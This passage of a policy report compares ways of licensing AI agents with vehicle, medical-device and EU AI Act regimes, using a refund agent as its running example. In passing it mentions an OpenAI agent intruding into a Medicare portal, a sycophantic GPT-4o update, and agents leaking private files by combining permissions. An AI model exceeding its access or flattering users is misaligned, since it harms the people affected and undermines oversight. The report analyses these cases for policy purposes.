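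Jain's reasons for the decision concerned behaviour, whereas the *Preparedness Framework*'s thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, so the decision doesn't show that the framework forced OpenAI to act. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. It fits the commitment OpenAI made after the sycophantic GPT-4o update to block releases over behaviour problems. The case shows that a company can stop a product based on its own tests, at some commercial cost, but it can't show how much harm the release would have caused or whether the same people would stop a more profitable model.

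OpenAI cancelled the release but hopes to train the same base model further and use it for future members of the GPT-6 family, each of which will have to pass its own gate. The cancellation didn't change GPT-6 Astra, the incumbent model. Under a licence, the findings would be a reason to check whether Astra has the same faults to a lesser degree.

### Fast gates with later correction

Some companies prefer a short test before release, followed by close monitoring and quick repairs, because live cases reveal failures that no test suite contains and delay also does harm. In an earlier example, one candidate would fail 700 fewer cases a day than its rival. If the shop delays that candidate for four more weeks of review, its customers experience 19,600 avoidable failures.

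Long reviews also take up staff time. Bhati calls the work of checking what agents produce a "verification tax" and cites research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on more than 100,000 software developers. Autonomous coding agents increased saved code changes by 180% but releases by only 30%. Bhati attributes the difference to review, testing and other later stages. The figures don't show how many of the unreleased changes deserved release, so we can't tell from them whether the checks were too slow. Bhati recommends matching the checks to the risk. A change to documentation needs little review, while a high-risk change may need independent tests, a security check and a canary release.

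David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 major launches at OpenAI, left the company and rejected this approach for frontier models. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he argued that releasing models and learning from their problems "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI laboratories to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection stop one person's error from causing a disaster. This is an experienced insider's judgement, and it applies most strongly where one failure could be catastrophic. The shop can afford to pay a refund twice, but it can correct the error only if someone notices, and customers seldom report a double refund.

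### Scoped and renewable permission

A licence limits the agent to the work that the shop's evidence covers. The agent can start with small refunds in two languages while the engineers collect evidence about the rest, and someone must decide to widen its scope. A licence also handles changes that nobody at the shop made, such as a new model behind the same name.

The main cost of having clerks approve refunds over €50 is labour. If there are 1,000 such refunds a day and each approval takes three minutes, the shop pays for 50 hours of work a day. Clerks who approve nearly everything may also stop reading carefully. To check for this, the shop could plant a few wrong proposals among the real ones and count how many the clerks catch.

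Renewing the licence also takes staff time. The 800 case reviews in the shadow-mode example took 40 hours, so repeating them for a weekly tool or model update would occupy one clerk full time. Engineers may then postpone a useful repair because it would end the licence. The shop could require less evidence for minor changes, such as a tool's new error message, but this gives engineers a reason to call every change minor. Someone outside the team should therefore classify the changes.

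Developers of frontier models face similar costs. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI also says that pausing its most capable models hurt its competitive position, and that it couldn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This is a good argument for common rules, because without them the most careful company is at the greatest disadvantage.

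The shop can combine the two approaches, depending on which actions it can undo. Refunds of up to €50 that are held for an hour can pass a quick gate and then run under a licence that the shop reviews often. Any new ability to send customers' personal data should pass a strict gate first, however good the monitoring is.

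## Licence-like rules for vehicles, medical software and AI

The shop writes and enforces its own refund licence and can relax the terms at any time. Companies that run driverless cars or sell medical software usually need prior approval from an outside authority, which can withdraw it. Most AI rules in Europe and the United States impose duties without requiring such approval.

| | Driverless vehicles in California | Medical software in the US | High-risk AI in the EU | Frontier AI in California and New York |
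| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before operation | Test miles, a safety case and a state permit | Federal authorisation, except for many low-risk devices | An assessment that most providers carry out themselves | Published safety plans, with no approval |
| Permitted scope | Named areas, road types, speeds and hours | The device's intended use | The purpose that the provider states | No set limit |
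| Later reports | Collisions, breakdowns and miles driven | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Serious incidents | Serious safety incidents |
| What can stop it | The state can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit. | The regulator can withdraw approval or go to court. | Authorities can order a system off the market. | The state can seek fines, but there is no permit to suspend. |

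### California's vehicle permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means operation outside a test programme. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a company seeking to deploy driverless vehicles must go through these stages in order and complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage for a light vehicle, or 500,000 for a heavy one.

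These miles can reveal common faults, but they are too few to measure the death rate. US roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a death are consistent with a rate 5,000 times as high. A company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no deadlier than average traffic.

The application therefore needs other evidence too. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the deployment rules, requires the company to describe a safety case that covers hardware and software failures, the driving system's intended behaviour, its AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The company must also submit a year of data on collisions and sudden braking. The DMV can consult outside experts, and it approves the application only if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk.

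The permit covers an operational design domain, the set of roads and conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself. The company must certify that the vehicle can't drive itself outside that domain. It needs the DMV's approval to add an area, road type or vehicle model, to change the operating hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. For a light vehicle, each request requires an updated safety case and 25,000 more test miles.

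That list doesn't include new versions of the driving software. If an update leaves the approved conditions alone and adds no undisclosed function, the company can generally install it without a new permit. The refund licence is stricter because it ends when the model changes. California's approach has a good reason, since requiring 25,000 miles for every update would keep known faults on the road for longer. But a bad update can reach the whole fleet before the state knows about it.

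The state then depends on reports. Companies report crashes and, every quarter, the miles driven and each time a driverless vehicle got stuck. They must file even when nothing happened. The mileage gives the DMV a measure of exposure, which most records of AI incidents lack. Each vehicle also records its sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company keeps the recording for three years. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule, so the DMV doesn't rely only on problems the companies identify themselves.

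A deployment permit lasts until the company gives it up or the DMV suspends or revokes it. Short of that, the DMV can require a smaller fleet, a smaller area, shorter hours or a human on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard or if the company has misrepresented safety information. If the company asks for a hearing, the DMV must hold it within 21 days, but an immediate suspension stays in force in the meantime.

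### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under an earlier version of these rules. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), another car hit a pedestrian on the evening of 2 October 2023, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

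Cruise met officials the next day. According to the order, the video they saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise didn't tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency, asked for the full recording and received it on 13 October. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing.

Cruise disputed this account, saying it had shown the officials the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full recording but had connection problems. Employees who knew about the second movement did not point it out. Whatever their intent, the DMV went more than a week without knowing about that movement, the most important fact about the crash.

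The DMV gave two reasons for the suspension. First, a single verified case was enough, without an incident rate, to show that the software could carry out a manoeuvre meant to be safe while a person lay under the car. The crash had happened under the deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned that Cruise's driverless test cars might behave the same way. Second, Cruise had left out what the car did, and the DMV can't judge a vehicle's safety without that information.

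Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023), so it could continue collecting evidence with someone ready to brake. After a suspension, the refund shop could likewise have clerks approve every payment while the engineers look for the fault.

One weakness the case also exposes is that the DMV found out about the second movement only because another agency mentioned it, while Cruise held the recording. Another is split responsibility, since the DMV shares jurisdiction with the California Public Utilities Commission, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The city had asked the commission to require safety standards before letting driverless services expand, and after the suspension it again called on the commission to reverse that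 expansion.

### FDA authorisation and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease. The three main routes to market are full approval for high-risk devices, clearance for devices shown to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and classification by the FDA of new, lower-risk kinds of device. Authorisation covers an intended use, so software authorised to help doctors assess skin lesions isn't automatically authorised for patients to use at home.

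After release, manufacturers must normally report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days, or within five working days if they need to act quickly to prevent substantial harm. The FDA can withdraw an approval, order a recall in serious cases or go to court to have devices seized.

Significant changes generally need a new application, which suits AI software badly because developers keep retraining it. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan should contain:

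1. A list of specific changes, such as retraining the model on new data or supporting another camera.
2. A protocol for each change, with the data, the tests, the acceptance criteria, and the way users will receive the update and learn about it.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

The FDA reviews the change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make a listed change without applying again, provided it follows the protocol and documents the result. If it departs significantly from the plan, it will probably need a new application and may face legal action. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), isn't binding.

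One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the original sensitivity is 95% and the margin is 2 points, the sensitivity must stay at or above 93% after every update. If each update were compared only with the one before it, ten updates could lower the sensitivity to 75% without breaking the rule.

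In the same example, a retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The plan didn't mention this improvement and contains no test for it, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can offer the feature. In another example, a manufacturer makes a listed change to ventilator software but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new authorisation.

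The refund shop could add such a plan to its licence, which currently ends with every new model or tool.

| Change | Condition in the plan |
| --- | --- |
| A newer model from the same provider | It passes at least 95% of the 500 tasks without a severe failure. In a canary release, its failure rate is at most 2 points above the original version's, with 95% confidence. |
| A clearer error message from the refund tool | It passes every incident test, including the one with a delayed payment confirmation. |
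| Refunds in Dutch | None, because the plan doesn't cover Dutch. The shop has to extend the licence first. |

Under the plan, the shop doesn't need a full renewal for each routine update. The plan also gives part of the decision back to the engineers, who judge whether their own change met the conditions. Someone outside the team would have to check a sample of those judgements.

### Medical devices that accept any question

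Change plans work when the manufacturer can say in advance what will change. This is much harder for devices built on generative AI, the subject of a discussion paper that FDA (2026) announced on 18 August. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), such devices accept open-ended inputs and can give different answers to similar questions. Many depend on another company's model, so the manufacturer may know little about how it was built.

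The FDA is considering an approach based on how doctors qualify. A device would first go through benchmarks of its medical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. For agents, these benchmarks could also cover planning and carrying out multi-step tasks, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The manufacturer would then have to confirm the results under clinical conditions, for example with old patient records, a shadow deployment or a prospective study. This order of evidence is close to the one for the refund agent.

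The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports. This is easier to defend for a tool that drafts a report for a radiologist, who can correct it, than for one that prescribes medicine by itself. The agency's proposed risk scale reflects this difference by rating devices on how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do.

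The FDA's paper creates no new requirements, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), although the agency intends to issue formal guidance. The comment period ended on 19 October.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include AI for listed purposes, such as recruitment or decisions about access to public benefits, and AI in certain products covered by other EU safety laws. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

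Under Article 43, the provider carries out this assessment itself for most of the listed purposes. It then signs a declaration that the system complies and puts the CE mark on it. An independent body takes part for some biometric systems and for many products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside assessment. For most high-risk systems, then, no authority reviews the evidence and grants permission. Providers can sell these systems once they declare compliance, and they have duties that continue after the sale.

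Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later, which answers OpenAI's argument for its slow warning about the Medicare portal. If a system proves dangerous, authorities can order the provider to correct or withdraw it, which is much like revoking a licence, although they never granted permission.

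The Act also has an equivalent of the FDA's change plans. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider described them in the original assessment.

These duties were to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk systems, so in practice they depend on the same dates.

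The refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because handling refunds isn't one of the listed purposes. The shop would mainly have to tell customers they are talking to an AI.

### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers of the most powerful models. The largest must publish a safety framework and a risk report for each new model they release. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but the Act doesn't require an independent audit.

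New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

Neither law requires state approval before release. Both rely on disclosure and fines, so a developer that breaks the rules can keep its model on the market while the state pursues a penalty.

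The definitions also leave gaps. Most of California's categories of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal saw unpublished statistics and hurt no one, so a similar intrusion in California probably wouldn't count. The state could therefore fail to learn of the near misses that would most help prevent a worse incident. Both laws apply to the company that develops the model, so neither requires anyone to report it if the shop's agent pays refunds twice because of a badly built tool.

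### Arguments over licences for general-purpose AI

A licence would let someone who doesn't profit from the release make the decision. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily and could have chosen not to. In the Cruise case, an authority made the decision against the company's interests. The power to suspend permits also helps an authority get information, because a company that hides evidence can lose its permit.

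US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to a licence in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would prohibit developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they comply with a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. David Robinson has similarly compared AI laboratories with nuclear plants, although he was describing how laboratories should work, not a particular law.

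In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. But in May 2025, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. By late 2026, OpenAI was calling for mandatory national requirements.

Delay is the most common objection. In California, a vehicle company can wait up to 60 business days, or 12 weeks, to learn that its application needs corrections. Nubank's team would have built about 19 versions of its support agent in that time. A change plan could reduce the delay, but only for changes the developer can predict.

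Licences can also keep small companies out of the market. If a regulator demanded a fixed amount of evidence, large companies could absorb the cost much more easily. The 800 case reviews in the shadow-mode example take 40 hours, whatever the company's size. An agent that saves clerks three minutes per case makes up those 40 hours in under an hour if it handles 20,000 cases a day, but needs four days if it handles 200.

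Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, warn in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting who may build advanced AI concentrates it in a few companies and creates single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse and accidents. Their argument is strongest against licences to develop models, because a licence for one use, such as paying refunds, would leave many companies free to build agents.

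In medicine, the disagreement is more about how to design the rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment, but it supports the FDA's idea of rating devices by how independently they operate and how much harm they could cause. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports his view that these models should neither count as commercial devices nor go unregulated.

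### Whether these models suit open-ended agents

The vehicle and medical rules transfer well to an agent with one job, such as the shop's refund agent. The payment system can enforce the agent's limits, much as a driverless car must be unable to drive itself outside its approved area. The shop can count cases, as California counts miles, and it can define what a wrong payment is.

These rules transfer less well to a general agent that might both book flights and edit a company's database. A mile is a rough measure of exposure, but it is the same unit for every car, whereas a thousand agent tasks could be spelling corrections or bank transfers. The regulator also couldn't list the permitted tasks in advance without removing the flexibility that makes the agent useful.

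A licence for an AI agent could limit what the agent can do. It might allow the agent to read public websites and draft messages, but require a person's approval before the agent spends money, deletes data or logs in to a new system. Software outside the model can enforce most of these limits whatever the user asks for. The main weakness is that harmless permissions can combine into a harmful result, as when an agent reads a private file and then includes its contents in a message. Testing each permission separately would not reveal this, so testers would have to try combinations.

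The FDA's comparison with doctors offers another answer, since a doctor's licence also covers cases that no examiner has foreseen. But examiners can assume that a person who handles difficult cases well will usually manage the easy ones, which is a riskier assumption for an agent because its abilities can be very uneven. A doctor's mistakes also affect one patient at a time, whereas a faulty update could change an agent's behaviour in thousands of cases on the same day. A licence modelled on a doctor's would need to limit how many cases the agent handles and require new tests after updates.

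Someone also has to hold the licence. A driverless-car company usually controls the vehicle's software and operation, so the DMV knows whom to suspend. With an agent, one company may supply the model, another the harness and a third the tools. A licence for the model wouldn't cover the shop's faulty refund tool. The shop is the better holder for the refund agent because it grants the permissions and can stop the payments. But the regulator wouldn't learn from the shop's licence that the provider had changed the model overnight, and the shop could meet its licence conditions only if the provider also had a duty to announce changes.
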